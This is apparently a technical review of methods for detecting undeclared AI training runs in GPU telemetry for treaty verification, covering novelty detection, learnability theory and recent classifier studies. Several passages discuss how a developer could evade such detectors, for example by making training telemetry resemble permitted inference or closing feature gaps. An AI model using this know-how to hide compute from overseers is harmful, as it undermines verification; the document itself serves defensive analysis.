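Schölkopf et al. (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, fit a function f that is positive inside S and negative outside it. Their method is known as the one-class support vector machine, and its function is

f(x) = (the sum, over fitting windows i, of αᵢ × k(xᵢ, x)) − ρ.

The kernel k measures how similar two windows are. A common choice is k(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²), which equals 1 for identical windows. With γ = 1, it falls to 0.37 at a distance of 1 and to about 0.0001 at a distance of 3. The sum therefore drops below ρ far from all the fitting data, so the region is bounded and its open space risk is low.

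The kernel also has a geometric meaning. It places each window at a point Φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions, where the method looks for a flat boundary between the data and the origin:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) × (the sum of ξᵢ), subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here w sets the direction of the boundary, n is the number of fitting windows, and ξᵢ is how far window i falls on the wrong side. The user chooses ν, which limits the share of fitting windows outside the region. With 1,000 windows and ν = 0.05, at most 50 can be outside. Most of the weights αᵢ are zero, so a few windows define the boundary.

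The user also chooses γ. If it is too large, the method draws a small separate region around each window and flags the next run of the same program. If it is too small, the region covers gaps where a different program could lie. New runs of familiar programs would show that γ is too large, but it would take examples of novel programs to show that it is too small.

Mahalanobis distance is simpler. It measures how far a window is from the mean of the familiar windows, allowing for how much each feature varies and which features move together:

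D(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix. With two features, this becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − r²),

where z₁ and z₂ are the distances from the mean in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the features.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that permitted inference jobs draw 400 watts and use 60 gigabytes of memory on average, with standard deviations of 50 watts and 10 gigabytes and a correlation of 0.8. If the features follow a bell curve, a threshold of D² = 9.2 flags 1% of permitted jobs.

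| Job | Power | Memory | D² | Permitted jobs farther out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 475 W | 75 GB | 2.5 | 29% |
| B | 475 W | 45 GB | 22.5 | 1 in 77,000 |
| C | 410 W | 62 GB | 0.04 | 98% |

Neither reading for job B is unusual by itself, but permitted jobs that draw more power normally use more memory too, so the detector flags the job. Job B could be a training run, or it could be the same chatbot after the company compressed its weights from 16 bits to 8, which saves memory. Job C could be a training run that uses typical amounts of power and memory.

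### Fitting on permitted work or on training

A verifier could fit either method on declared, permitted workloads and send inspectors to investigate whatever departs from them. This suits an agreement like Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which would allow inference on existing models. Alternatively, the verifier could fit the method on known training runs and label a job "training" only if it resembles them. If a technical change makes jobs look unlike the fitted data, the first approach can flag permitted work, while the second can miss training.

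| What changes | Detector fitted on permitted work | Detector fitted on known training |
|---|---|---|
| New architecture | False alarms when a company serves the new model to users; probably catches its training run | Misses the training run if its telemetry looks unfamiliar |
| New GPU model | False alarms on most permitted jobs | Misses most training runs |
| Software update | False alarms on permitted jobs that now run differently | Misses training runs that now run differently |

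These are the most likely errors, but an update could also lower a training run's power draw until the run looks like permitted inference. A detector fitted on permitted work would then miss it.

A new GPU model has the largest effect because it changes the telemetry of every job at once. A V100 draws up to about 300 watts and an H100 up to about 700, so a detector fitted on V100 inference would flag much of the same inference on an H100, and the operator would notice the many alarms. A detector fitted on V100 training might raise no alarms on the new chips, and the operator might not notice the failure because an honest site would also produce none.

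After such a change, someone has to collect new examples of familiar workloads. A verifier can run known training programs on the new chip, which takes some computing time. Examples of permitted work would more likely come from customers' logs, and the detector would then treat any undeclared training in those logs as normal.

A detector fitted on permitted work is also harder to evade than one fitted on known training, because a developer has to make training look like inference. A detector fitted on known training can be evaded by a run that looks unlike any on file, as a run with a new design might by accident. Fitting on permitted work therefore seems better for catching hidden training, provided that inspectors can deal with the alarms. That is plausible at a site that serves a dozen declared models. At a site like Volta, where Taxonomist labelled nearly all of the users' ordinary jobs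 "unknown", inspectors would have to look at almost every job.

### Purpose and appearance

A novelty score depends only on the telemetry, but a job's telemetry can change while its purpose stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same distinction for images. A photograph and a cartoon of a cat look different but have the same correct label, which is called covariate shift. An airplane shown to a cat-and-dog classifier is a semantic shift, because neither label is correct.

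For a rule on AI compute, the semantic shift that matters is a change from inference to training. A new chip, a hotter room or a compressed model changes only how the telemetry looks, and the monitoring equipment can change that too. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026), a study of GPU nodes at the German computing centre GWDG, looks for early signs of failure in rising temperatures and in telemetry that degrades or disappears. These signs are useful to maintenance staff, but they could also set off a verifier's novelty detector when the customer's program hasn't changed.

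The reverse case is worse for a verifier. A customer who switched from prefill to training would change the purpose of the job, but judging by Rahman and Tajdari's measurements, a detector that relied on arithmetic intensity could register almost no difference.

*Seeing is believing* (Chen, Chien and colleagues, 2025) presents Unveil, a system designed to detect changes in appearance. It helps cloud operators find faults that slow a job without crashing it, such as a communication process on the wrong processor or a cap on GPU power. Like a verifier, the operator cannot see inside the customer's job.

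Unveil takes about 400 readings from each host ten times a second and cuts them into overlapping three-second windows. It compares each window with earlier windows of the same job using three methods. One counts standard deviations from the mean (z-scores), and another uses Mahalanobis distance. The third is an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats a window as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest. Unveil flags a window if at least two methods classify it as unusual, then compares the readings that differ most from the earlier windows with signatures of known faults.

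The researchers built the signatures on V100s and tested the system on a cluster with 16 newer L40S GPUs, with and without deliberate faults.

| Method | Flagged windows that matched the fault's signature | Windows with that signature that it flagged | Healthy-run windows flagged and matched to a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-scores | 6.2% | 81.3% | 3.2% |
| Isolation forest | 41.6% | 39.5% | 2.3% |
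| Mahalanobis distance | 23.4% | 15.6% | 0% |
| At least two of the three | 40.0% | 51.2% | 0% |

The last column is a share of flagged windows. The 0% leaves out healthy windows that Unveil flagged but could not match to any fault, so it is not a false-positive rate. Chen and colleagues also had no independent record of which windows a fault had affected, so the table shows how well the alarms agree with the signatures, not how often either was right.

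Chen and colleagues' comparison with an older system, Prodigy, is more worrying for anyone who wants to fit a detector on permitted work. Prodigy learns to reconstruct readings from healthy runs and flags windows that it reconstructs badly. They fitted it on one healthy run of a small language model's fine-tuning, then repeated the same job on the same machines. More than half of the reconstruction errors from the healthy repeats were above the alarm threshold. One run is very little data to fit on, and the test came from the team behind a competing system. But the program and hardware were unchanged, so ordinary variation between runs can cause many false alarms.

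Chen and colleagues' comparison also includes *eACGM* (2025), which fits a Gaussian mixture model to GPU readings. In its own test, eACGM was 65% accurate at detecting when several processes were competing for a GPU. When Chen and colleagues ran it from outside the customer's virtual machine, it could not distinguish healthy runs from runs with a misplaced process.

Unveil needs no healthy baseline because it compares each job with itself, starting with its first five windows, or about seven seconds. This makes it unsuitable for detecting training, because if a job trains steadily from the start, training becomes the reference. In the fine-tuning experiments, the healthy job was itself AI training. If a job switched from inference to training halfway through, Unveil might flag the switch, but the new windows would gradually become part of the reference.

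### When familiar examples are enough

More data would help with variation between runs, but there are limits to what any amount of familiar data can teach. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a conference paper from 2022 that set out to find those limits. They measure a detector's total error as

R = (1 − π) × R_in + π × R_out,

where R_in is the error on familiar data, R_out is the error on novel data, and π is the share of novel data in use. The problem is learnable if some algorithm gets as close as one likes to the lowest possible error as familiar examples accumulate. It must do this for every combination of familiar and novel data under consideration.

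They prove that this is impossible if any combination is allowed, largely because familiar and novel data can overlap. Suppose that 20% of permitted windows and 60% of training windows fall in the same small region. If training makes up 10% of all windows, then 18% of all windows are permitted ones in this region and 6% are training ones, so the detector should accept the region. If training makes up half of all windows, the figures are 10% and 30%, and the detector should flag it. The fitting data contain only permitted windows and look the same in both cases, so collecting more of them cannot show whether the detector should accept or flag the region.

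Fang and colleagues then show that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and novel data never overlap. One of their theorems proves this for classifiers that have limited flexibility, as measured by VC dimension, and can accept infinitely many inputs. Limited flexibility normally makes learning possible in ordinary classification, but it isn't enough here because any finite sample leaves gaps where novel data could lie.

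Detection is learnable in some cases, such as when the number of possible inputs is finite, there is one familiar class, and the detector can draw almost any boundary. Telemetry has a finite number of possible inputs because software records each reading to a limited number of digits, but the number is so large that nobody could collect enough data to rely on this result. A half-minute window of Rahman and Tajdari's readings contains 270 numbers, and if each could take only 100 values, there would be 10^540 possible windows. Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different algorithms.

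Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the theory is unnecessarily pessimistic. Fang and colleagues' definition requires a single amount of data that suffices for every case. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider a weaker guarantee, in which the algorithm eventually succeeds but the amount of data it needs can't be known in advance. Several of the impossible cases become possible under this weaker definition.

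Non-overlap alone is still not enough, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Requiring novel data to lie more than a fixed distance τ from familiar data is enough, because the detector can then accept every point within τ of a familiar example and flag the rest. It never accepts a novel point, and its false alarms decline as examples cover more of the familiar region. If that region has a known maximum size, the stronger guarantee also holds. Similar results hold for smooth distributions, even without a fixed gap.

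GPU readings fall within known limits, so the guarantee for AI training depends mainly on the gap between training and inference readings. Arithmetic intensity has no gap, since Rahman and Tajdari's sweep found inference inside the training range. Other features might have one, but a developer who wanted to hide training could try to close it. The theorem also assumes that the detector should flag every unfamiliar job. A newly released chatbot counts as novel even if the rule permits it, so the guarantee would not limit false alarms caused by the chatbot.

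### Does unfamiliar mean different?

Li and colleagues argue that common methods fail because they do not test whether an input comes from a different source. Distance methods test whether the input's features are far from those in the fitting data, and uncertainty methods test whether the classifier's output is uncertain among the known labels.

In one experiment, a network was trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks. Mahalanobis distance on its internal features then detected dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Its training had not required separating cats from dogs, so its features for the two largely overlapped. Methods based on model uncertainty also did badly. Across 14 image models, thresholds that kept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. A language model that was 96.3% accurate on its own task accepted over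 90% of examples from two other collections.

Features irrelevant to the difference also make detection less accurate. Keeping only the relevant ones improved the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the relevant features differed between unfamiliar collections, and choosing them required examples of what the detector was supposed to find.

Even a perfect description of the familiar data doesn't solve this. Bayes' rule gives

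P(novel | x) ÷ P(familiar | x) = (π ÷ (1 − π)) × p(x | novel) ÷ p(x | familiar).

A novelty detector estimates only p(x | familiar). Li and colleagues illustrate this limitation with two bell curves, which could represent power draw. Suppose permitted jobs average 300 watts and training jobs average 400, both with a standard deviation of 50 watts. Ranking jobs by their distance from 300 watts gives an AUROC of about 86%. Ranking them by power gives 92%, because low-power jobs are almost certainly permitted and ranking by distance wrongly marks them as suspicious. But a verifier needs to know something about training to prefer the second ranking.

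Li and colleagues agree that larger models help by learning better features. But even with features from the largest model they tested, a linear classifier trained on images from both known and new classes fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult collection. Including some examples from outside the known classes in a classifier's training improved detection of most kinds of new class, but lowered its accuracy by more than 10 points on known classes whose appearance had changed.

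They also tried adding an "other" class, training a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". The network recognised bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice. Garov and Chaudhuri are more optimistic about current methods, which do reasonably well on standard tests. They suggest that real data may have helpful properties that the theoretical worst cases lack.

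Whether part of the criticism applies to telemetry depends on the features. A network fitted to separate known programs, like the one in the Summit study, may have discarded whatever distinguishes training from other work. Computing distance directly on power and memory avoids that problem but still gives weight to irrelevant differences such as temperature. Li and colleagues accept that an extra class can work if its examples have something in common and represent the data the system will receive. Most training runs have the same three phases in common. A verifier who has examples of training should therefore use them, even when most other jobs have no labels.

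### Learning from positive and unlabelled jobs

Positive-unlabelled learning fits a classifier on some confirmed AI training jobs (the positives) and a large log of unlabelled jobs that contains both training and other work. The log includes examples of what else the site runs, and nobody has to label them first.

The standard version begins by fitting an ordinary classifier to predict whether a job has a label. Let g(x) be the probability that it does. If the labelled jobs are a random sample of all training jobs, then

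g(x) = c × P(training | x),

where c is the share of training jobs that have labels. Dividing g(x) by c therefore gives the probability that the job is training.

Suppose a facility has logs of 10,000 jobs, of which 200 are confirmed training runs, and g averages 0.25 on confirmed runs held out of the fitting data. If training is easy to tell from everything else, c is about 0.25, so the logs contain about 800 training jobs, 600 of them unlabelled. A job with g(x) = 0.2 has an 80% chance of being training, even though the classifier gives it only a 20% chance of being labelled. If training and other work overlap, the average is lower than c, and the method overestimates how much training there is.

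The MIT Supercloud collection has this form, since all its labelled jobs are training and most of its jobs have no label. But the organisers ran the labelled jobs themselves, so these jobs are not a random sample of users' training jobs. The formula for c would therefore not hold, although the classifier could still rank jobs by how much they resemble the labelled runs.

The same assumption is a bigger problem for enforcement. Confirmed runs would come mostly from developers who declare their work or use standard designs. A hidden run with an unusual design would be in the unlabelled log with the simulations, and the classifier could learn to treat its features as signs of work other than training. Positive-unlabelled learning should therefore reduce false alarms from a site's routine programs more than it reduces misses of deliberately hidden training. To measure either effect, the verifier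 would still have to identify a random sample of the unlabelled jobs.

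## Detecting training in workloads the detector has never seen

Unlike the supercomputer experiments, two 2026 studies tested detectors on held-out jobs labelled as training or not training. Rahman and Tajdari used the GPUs' own telemetry, and Gargiulo and Kulp used a current probe. Both studies report accuracies of about 97% or more on unseen data. How useful these results are to a verifier depends on how that data differed from the data the classifiers learned from.

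### What "unseen" can mean

| What is new | What the researcher holds out | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| A window of a known job | Some windows of every job | The classifier recognises jobs it has already met |
| A job | Every window of some jobs | It works on further runs of known workloads |
| A model | Every job that uses certain networks | It detects the training of similar networks under the same conditions |
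| A GPU type | Every job on certain chips | It works when known workloads move to a new chip |
| A kind of program | A whole category, such as all rendering | It copes with work that nobody thought to include |
| A facility | Every job from certain sites | It works with other users, software and equipment |

The first test is close to worthless because Rahman and Tajdari's 30-second windows start every 15 seconds. Neighbouring windows share half their readings, so a classifier trained on one has already been trained on half of the other.

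The most important tests for a verifier are those on new models and new kinds of program. Tests on new models measure how many training runs the detector misses, and tests on new kinds of program measure how often it wrongly flags other workloads as training. A detector could do very well on one and badly on the other.

In practice, several things will be new at once. A company might train an unfamiliar model on a new chip in a building the verifier has never monitored. Neither study reports a test that deliberately combines such changes, and good scores on each change separately don't guarantee a good score on the combination.

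### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop card to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. The recordings total about 117 GPU-hours. There were 867 training runs (421 of them disguised), 352 inference runs and 185 runs that were neither. The training runs include small image and text networks as well as language models with 7 to 70 billion weights split across several GPUs. The inference runs are mostly language models, the largest with 671 billion weights.

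It isn't clear how many different workloads these runs represent. The paper gives a total of 162, but its two breakdowns by category add up to 149 and 152. The breakdowns differ because one lists 16 workloads that involve no machine learning and the other lists 19.

The classifier proposed for deployment has two stages. The first random forest uses 166 features to detect whether a window comes from machine learning. If it does, a second forest classifies the job as training or inference. The second forest doesn't use the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, which keeps it from memorising how much power a particular chip draws.

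However, the second forest is fitted only on machine-learning jobs. If the first forest misclassifies a simulation as machine learning, the second has to label it training or inference, much as the MIT classifier had to give every job the name of a network. The first forest relies heavily on memory use and power draw, so the simulations it is most likely to misclassify are those that fill the memory and keep the chip busy.

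Rahman and Tajdari report 98.21% accuracy on 30-second windows, with a detection rate of 98.90% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. They kept all windows from a run together when they split the data, which avoids the leakage that may affect the MIT result. But they assigned runs to five groups at random, and with about nine runs per workload, nearly every test run would have had other runs of the same workload in the fitting data. In the terms of the table above, these figures are for new jobs, not new models or new kinds of program.

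The paper calls the 98.21% a "non-adversarial" baseline, meaning that nobody was trying to hide anything, but at least 413 of the runs behind it must have been disguised. The figure covers 1,396 runs, and only 983 of the 1,404 were undisguised. The abstract's description of it as accuracy "across the whole corpus" is closer.

For undisguised runs alone, Rahman and Tajdari report 100% accuracy when the fitting data include other runs from the same GPU. This is hard to reconcile with the 3.06% false-positive rate, because all the disguised runs were training runs, so every false positive must have come from undisguised work. Perhaps they fitted the 100% classifier without any disguised runs, which would make training easier to separate from everything else. In that case, the false positives may result from including disguised examples. The 100% could also count whole runs instead of windows.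 The paper doesn't settle this, which matters to a regulator because a detector in real use would need the disguised examples. Deliberate disguise lowers detection in both studies, especially when the fitting data don't include that form of disguise.

### What an average of 97.6% can hide

Rahman and Tajdari also ran a test closer to what a verifier needs. They fitted the classifier on all but one of the undisguised workloads, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each workload. Average accuracy was 97.6%.

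There were 90 workloads: 34 undisguised training workloads, 40 inference workloads and, by the lower count, 16 others. If each counts equally, an average error of 2.4% is equivalent to misclassifying every window of about 2.2 workloads. The errors might be spread evenly, at about one window in 40 of every workload, or confined to about three workloads, with two always misclassified and the third misclassified a sixth of the time.

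These two cases have the same average but different consequences. In the first, a verifier could watch a job for several minutes and go with the majority of windows, which would nearly always give the right answer. In the second, watching for longer doesn't help. The two misread workloads would set off a false alarm on every run if they are simulations, and the detector would never catch them if they are training.

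The average also combines misses with false positives. Here is how large each error rate would be if all the mistakes were in one group.

| Group with all the mistakes | Workloads | Error rate within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 34 | 6.4% missed |
| Inference | 40 | 5.4% falsely flagged |
| Neither | 16 | 13.5% falsely flagged |

The paper reports only the average, 97.6%, so any of these is possible. Scores for each workload would be much more informative.

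Leaving out one workload is also a weaker test than leaving out one kind of program. The inference runs include Qwen 2.5 language models with 3 to 72 billion weights. If each size counts as a workload, a classifier tested on one size has already been fitted to similar models of other sizes. A test of new kinds of program would remove all the cryptocurrency mining, or all the rendering, from the fitting data and then test the classifier on it. Rahman and Tajdari report no such test, although they could run it on the recordings they already have.

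### New GPUs

To see how well the classifier works on new hardware, Rahman and Tajdari tested it on each of nine GPU models after fitting it on the other eight. They report 100% accuracy for every GPU except the B200, whose accuracy is 99.4% in the text and 99.80% in the table. These scores are higher than the 98.21% for a classifier fitted on all nine, so they probably leave out the disguised runs.

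This result is encouraging and better than the fixed thresholds in the previous section would suggest, but it depends on fitting the classifier on a variety of chips. Classifiers fitted on a single data-centre GPU still scored above 90% on other data-centre GPUs, but those fitted on one consumer card often scored below 50%, worse than chance, on data-centre chips.

The held-out chip also usually had a close relative among the other eight. The two A100s differ in memory size, and the H100 and H200 belong to the same generation. Only the laptop card had no other chip from its generation in the set, so its 100% is the only result for a generation the classifier had never seen. The test also used many of the same workloads on the old and new chips. It shows that a verifier might not have to start again when a data centre buys new NVIDIA hardware, but it does not cover new programs written for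 that hardware. It also does not cover chips from AMD, Huawei, Google or Amazon, which Rahman and Tajdari list as a gap.

The classifier was still 98.15% accurate on five-second windows, which hold only about five values of each reading. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* puts a typical step of large-scale training at about one second, and readings taken once a second can't follow a cycle that fast. At least in these short windows, the classifier must get most of its information from how high and how steady the readings are, or from slower changes. Those may be reliable signs of training among the programs in the collection, but a program from outside it could have similar readings for other reasons. Such a program would be less likely to reproduce every phase of a training step.

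### Seventeen language models on one H200

Gargiulo and Kulp can see those phases because their probe takes ten million readings a second. Their 930 recordings of ordinary work all come from one H200. They ran each of 17 open language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, ten times as inference and ten times in each of three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, adapter training, and training that processes several batches before each update. The other 250 recordings are of 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip.

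For each model, the training and inference recordings use the same batch size and differ only in the task, so the classifier can't distinguish them by model size or batch size. All the inference is prefill rather than decode, and prefill is the kind of inference closest to training in arithmetic intensity.

Gargiulo and Kulp divided the models into five groups and tested the detector on each group after fitting it on the other four. Averaged over eight repetitions, accuracy was 97% and macro-F1 was 0.955. A detector that always answered "training" would have been right for 510 of the 930 recordings, or 55%. When they reduced the data to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy was still 94.6%.

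The optimizer update gives a physical reason to expect this to work on other models, since it should cause a brief drop in activity whether a network processes text or images. In the recordings, 1.47% of the signal's power during the update was above 20 kHz, compared with 0.41% in the forward pass, 0.45% in the backward pass and 0.39% in inference. The phases differ most clearly below 200 Hz, so the classifier does not need ten million readings a second.

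Gargiulo and Kulp made sure every training recording contained at least one complete update. For three models, they reduced the number of batches between updates so a full cycle would fit into five seconds. The 97% therefore applies to windows with a complete update. A monitor that starts recording at an arbitrary moment would also record training windows without one.

The held-out models were also fairly similar to the models in the fitting data. All 17 are language models, and three are different sizes of Qwen3, so when a Qwen3 model was held out, the fitting data usually included another size. It is reasonable to conclude that the detector works on another language model of familiar design on the same GPU. Extending that conclusion to an image generator or a network with a new architecture would require further extrapolation.

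In a later partial replication, Kimpson recorded 300 traces following the same design and reached a macro-F1 of 0.933 with each group held out in turn. This is slightly below the original score, but close enough to suggest that the original result was not a fluke. He also used an H200 hosted by the same company, so the replication does not test a different chip or kind of facility.

### Were the other programs held out too?

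Gargiulo and Kulp describe their groups as groups of models, but non-AI workloads such as sorting programs have no model, and the paper does not explain how the 250 non-AI recordings were divided. If each of the 25 workloads formed its own group, the result also covers unfamiliar programs. If they assigned the ten recordings of each workload to groups at random, the classifier had nearly always been trained on other recordings of the program it was being tested on. They have released all the recordings, so anyone could test both ways of dividing them and compare the false-positive rates.

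Even the stricter version would be a limited test, because most of the 25 are single operations repeated without a break. They include four kinds of matrix multiplication, two Fourier transforms, a sort, a histogram and several ways of moving data around in memory. A weather model combines many such operations and repeats the combination at every time step, so it has phases of heavy arithmetic and memory-bound work that a single repeated operation lacks. Its power draw may rise and fall regularly with these phases, and a detector could mistake that pattern for training.

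Rahman and Tajdari's list is closer to real use. Their 185 runs without machine learning consist of 65 of scientific computing, 36 of cryptocurrency mining, 36 of rendering or video processing, 34 of idle chips and 14 others. But they acknowledge that real data centres run a wider variety of programs, and name multi-user inference serving, data processing and predictive analytics as notable gaps.

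Multi-user serving is a serious omission because it is the main activity that a treaty like Scher and colleagues' draft would permit. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes how a server that handles many customers adds requests to its batch and removes them at every step. This should make the server's rhythm less regular than that of training. Serving many users also keeps the chip busier than serving one, which could make its average readings look more like training. Without recordings of multi-user serving, there is no way to tell which effect is stronger.

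Both studies vary the training runs a great deal, changing the model, its size, the training method and, in one study, the number of GPUs. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid missing training runs. But the researchers chose a short list of non-training workloads to represent everything else a GPU can do, and collecting more training runs will not fix this imbalance.

The length of the list limits what even a perfect score could show, as it did for the six unwanted programs in the Taxonomist test. Even if the researchers had drawn their non-AI programs at random, which neither team did, a detector that was right about every held-out program could still misread this share of the others, at the same 95% confidence level:

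| Programs tested, all classified correctly | Share of other programs it could still misread |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

### What real systems run

Requiring three hundred programs seems reasonable, since one university runs about that many non-AI applications on its GPUs. In *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage* (2023), Weakley, Michael and colleagues found 645 applications that had used the GPUs on two systems at Indiana University. A panel of specialists judged that 53% of them were AI applications, which leaves about 300 that were not. The non-AI applications accounted for 37% of the total running time.

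Rahman and Tajdari cite the 2023 paper by Weakley and colleagues, alongside the MIT challenge, to support the claim that it is feasible to distinguish machine learning from other computing. The paper contains no classifier that does this. Their reference list gives a different title and the year 2025, but its link leads to the 2023 paper. Weakley and colleagues collected GPU readings only to measure how busy the chips were. The panel decided which applications were AI using records of the software each job used and researchers' descriptions of their projects, neither of which is telemetry.

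The Indiana paper supports the claim no better than the MIT challenge does, but it shows that ordinary GPU use is much less regular than a test collection. Of the 295,470 jobs that requested GPUs, 53% never used one. In the rest, the GPUs were active for only 26% of the time on average. Gargiulo and Kulp's workloads, by contrast, ran in a continuous loop for the whole recording. A real training job that keeps stopping to wait for data could look quite different, and so could a real simulation.

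A later study, *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how programs outside a test collection might behave. It grouped 18 programs by their power draw and by how heavily they used the chip's processors and memory. The programs came from graph analysis, scientific simulation and machine learning, and some combined simulation with machine learning. Programs from different fields had similar characteristics, which helps with power management, the study's aim. In a test that held out each of 11 programs in turn, the study's system predicted power use with an average error of 4%. A fluid-dynamics code can be an acceptable match for a new neural network when the goal is to manage power, but the same match would be an error in a training detector.

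One of their examples is LSMS, a materials-science program that runs only one step of its calculation, a matrix inversion, on the GPU. The GPU stays near idle at about 170 watts while the CPU does the rest of the calculation, then jumps to very high power for the inversion. Each cycle takes tens of seconds, longer than a typical training step, but like training it alternates regularly between busy and quiet phases. Gargiulo and Kulp's looped operations and idle chip would not prepare a classifier for this pattern in a program that isn't training.

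A novelty detector flags any work unlike its training recordings, so it does not need examples of every program. Kimpson measured how often this causes false alarms when the unfamiliar work is permitted. He fitted his detector on recordings of the operator's declared work, which consisted of decode, prefill and idle time. On a later day, it wrongly flagged only 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones. When he left prefill out of the recordings, the detector flagged 100% of prefill windows. When he fitted it on decode alone, it was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time.

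An inspector would at least notice alarms like these and could add the missing recordings. Another combination was worse because its failure was harder to notice. Kimpson fitted the detector on decode alone but set the threshold using both decode and idle recordings. Idle time looked so unlike decode that the threshold rose from 0.629 to 0.786, above the scores of nearly all training. The detector then flagged only 0.17% of the windows from undisguised training, instead of 100%. It also gave no alarms on decode or idle time, so it seemed to be working. An inspector could discover the fault by running a known training job on the monitored chip and checking that the alarm goes off.

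### Beyond eight GPUs

No recording in these studies comes from more than eight GPUs. At the speed assumed earlier, 4×10^14 operations per second for each GPU, eight GPUs would take 36 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the lowest limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty. All 117 GPU-hours of Rahman and Tajdari's recordings would total about 1.7×10^20 FLOP at that speed, or a sixtieth of the limit. So none of the runs would count as large-model training under any of the proposed rules.

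The short recordings are a smaller problem than the number of GPUs. The classifier scores one window at a time, and a long run consists of many similar windows, but the number of GPUs changes what happens within each window. When many GPUs train one network, they often divide the weights among themselves, and each GPU updates only its own share, so the update takes less time on each chip. The GPUs also have to exchange results during every step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* attributes the low-power part of the step to this communication in its model of large-scale training. The optimizer update that Gargiulo and Kulp found so distinctive on a single H200 may therefore be harder to see in a large run, and pauses for communication may be the more visible sign.

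Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to be easier to recognise because training involves so much communication between chips. They write that their classifier learned to recognise traffic on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs in a server. But none of their nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier can have learned only its effects on readings such as power and utilization. Training on many GPUs may still be distinctive, but runs that span several servers use other connections, which they caution could change the results.

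The only evidence here about a whole facility is simulated. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* generates power curves for one large job running alongside eight small training and fine-tuning jobs, all measured by a single meter. From five minutes of readings, its detector found at least 96% of undisguised large training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In the comparison cases, the large job was always inference. The published model behind the simulation did not include inference, so the researchers designed the inference power curve themselves and made it fluctuate strongly so that the test would not be too easy.

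The detector had not seen any of the simulated training runs before, but the same formula generated all of them, at 0.5 to 1.5 steps per second. The 96% therefore applies only to runs that behave as the formula predicts. Testing whether real runs do would require power recordings from a working training cluster, and from the serving clusters and supercomputers that a detector should not flag.

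## False alarms, missed runs and base rates

On new runs of mostly familiar workloads, Rahman and Tajdari's detector flagged 98.90% of training windows and 3.06% of non-training windows. Researchers measure both rates by counting flags on windows whose kind they already know. An inspector starts with a flag and has to judge what kind of job caused it, which requires both rates and the base rate, the share of all windows that are training.

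Suppose a site produces N windows and a share π of them are training. Let D be the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. The detector flags πDN training windows and (1 − π)FN others, so

precision = πD ÷ (πD + (1 − π)F).

This is Bayes' rule. It is easier to use in the form of odds:

precision ÷ (1 − precision) = (π ÷ (1 − π)) × (D ÷ F).

For Rahman and Tajdari's detector, D ÷ F is about 32, so a flag multiplies the odds of training by about 32. The resulting odds depend on how common training is. If half of all windows are training, even odds become about 32 to 1. If one window in a hundred is training, odds of 1 to 99 become about 1 to 3.

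| Training windows | True flags per 100,000 windows | False flags per 100,000 windows | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 49,450 | 1,530 | 97% |
| 3 in 10 | 29,670 | 2,142 | 93% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,890 | 2,754 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 3,060 | 0.3% |

From the top row to the bottom, true flags fall by a factor of 5,000, while false flags only double. Half of the flags are correct when about one window in 33 is training.

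When training is rare, a better detection rate barely improves precision. If one in a hundred cases is training, raising the detection rate D from 98.90% to 100% leaves precision at 25%. Cutting the false-alarm rate F to a tenth of its value raises precision to 77%.

At the same base rate, only about one unflagged window in 8,700 is training, in large part because training is rare. For a verifier worried about one particular hidden run, the miss rate (1.1% here) is more useful because it does not depend on how common training is.

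### Windows, jobs and programs

Inspectors investigate jobs, and a job contains many windows. An hour holds 120 half-minute windows laid end to end. If the detector's errors were independent and one flagged window were enough to flag a job, the share of non-training jobs flagged within an hour would be

1 − 0.9694^120 ≈ 98%.

A verifier would want a better rule, such as Kimpson's, which needs three flagged windows out of five and so uses two and a half minutes of telemetry. If errors were independent, this rule would lower the false-positive rate to about 0.03%, and the detector would miss almost nothing. At a base rate of one in a thousand, precision would rise from 3% to 79%.

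Unfortunately, the errors may not be independent, because all the windows of a job come from the same program. As with the 97.6% average for held-out workloads, a few programs could account for most of them. Let q be the share of a program's windows that the detector misreads. Over a long job, a majority vote clears the program if q is below one half and flags it if q is above. Here are three ways to get the same 3.06% per window, supposing that every program runs equally often:

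| Errors on non-training programs | False-positive rate per window | After a majority vote over a long job |
|---|---|---|
| Every program misread in 3.06% of its windows | 3.06% | Close to 0% |
| 3.06% of programs misread in every window | 3.06% | 3.06% |
| 6% of programs misread in 51% of their windows | 3.06% | 6% |

Voting can remove the false alarms, leave them unchanged or double them, and the rate per window does not show which. Likewise, a detector with a miss rate of 1.1% per window could, after voting, catch every training program or miss about 2% of them for as long as they run.

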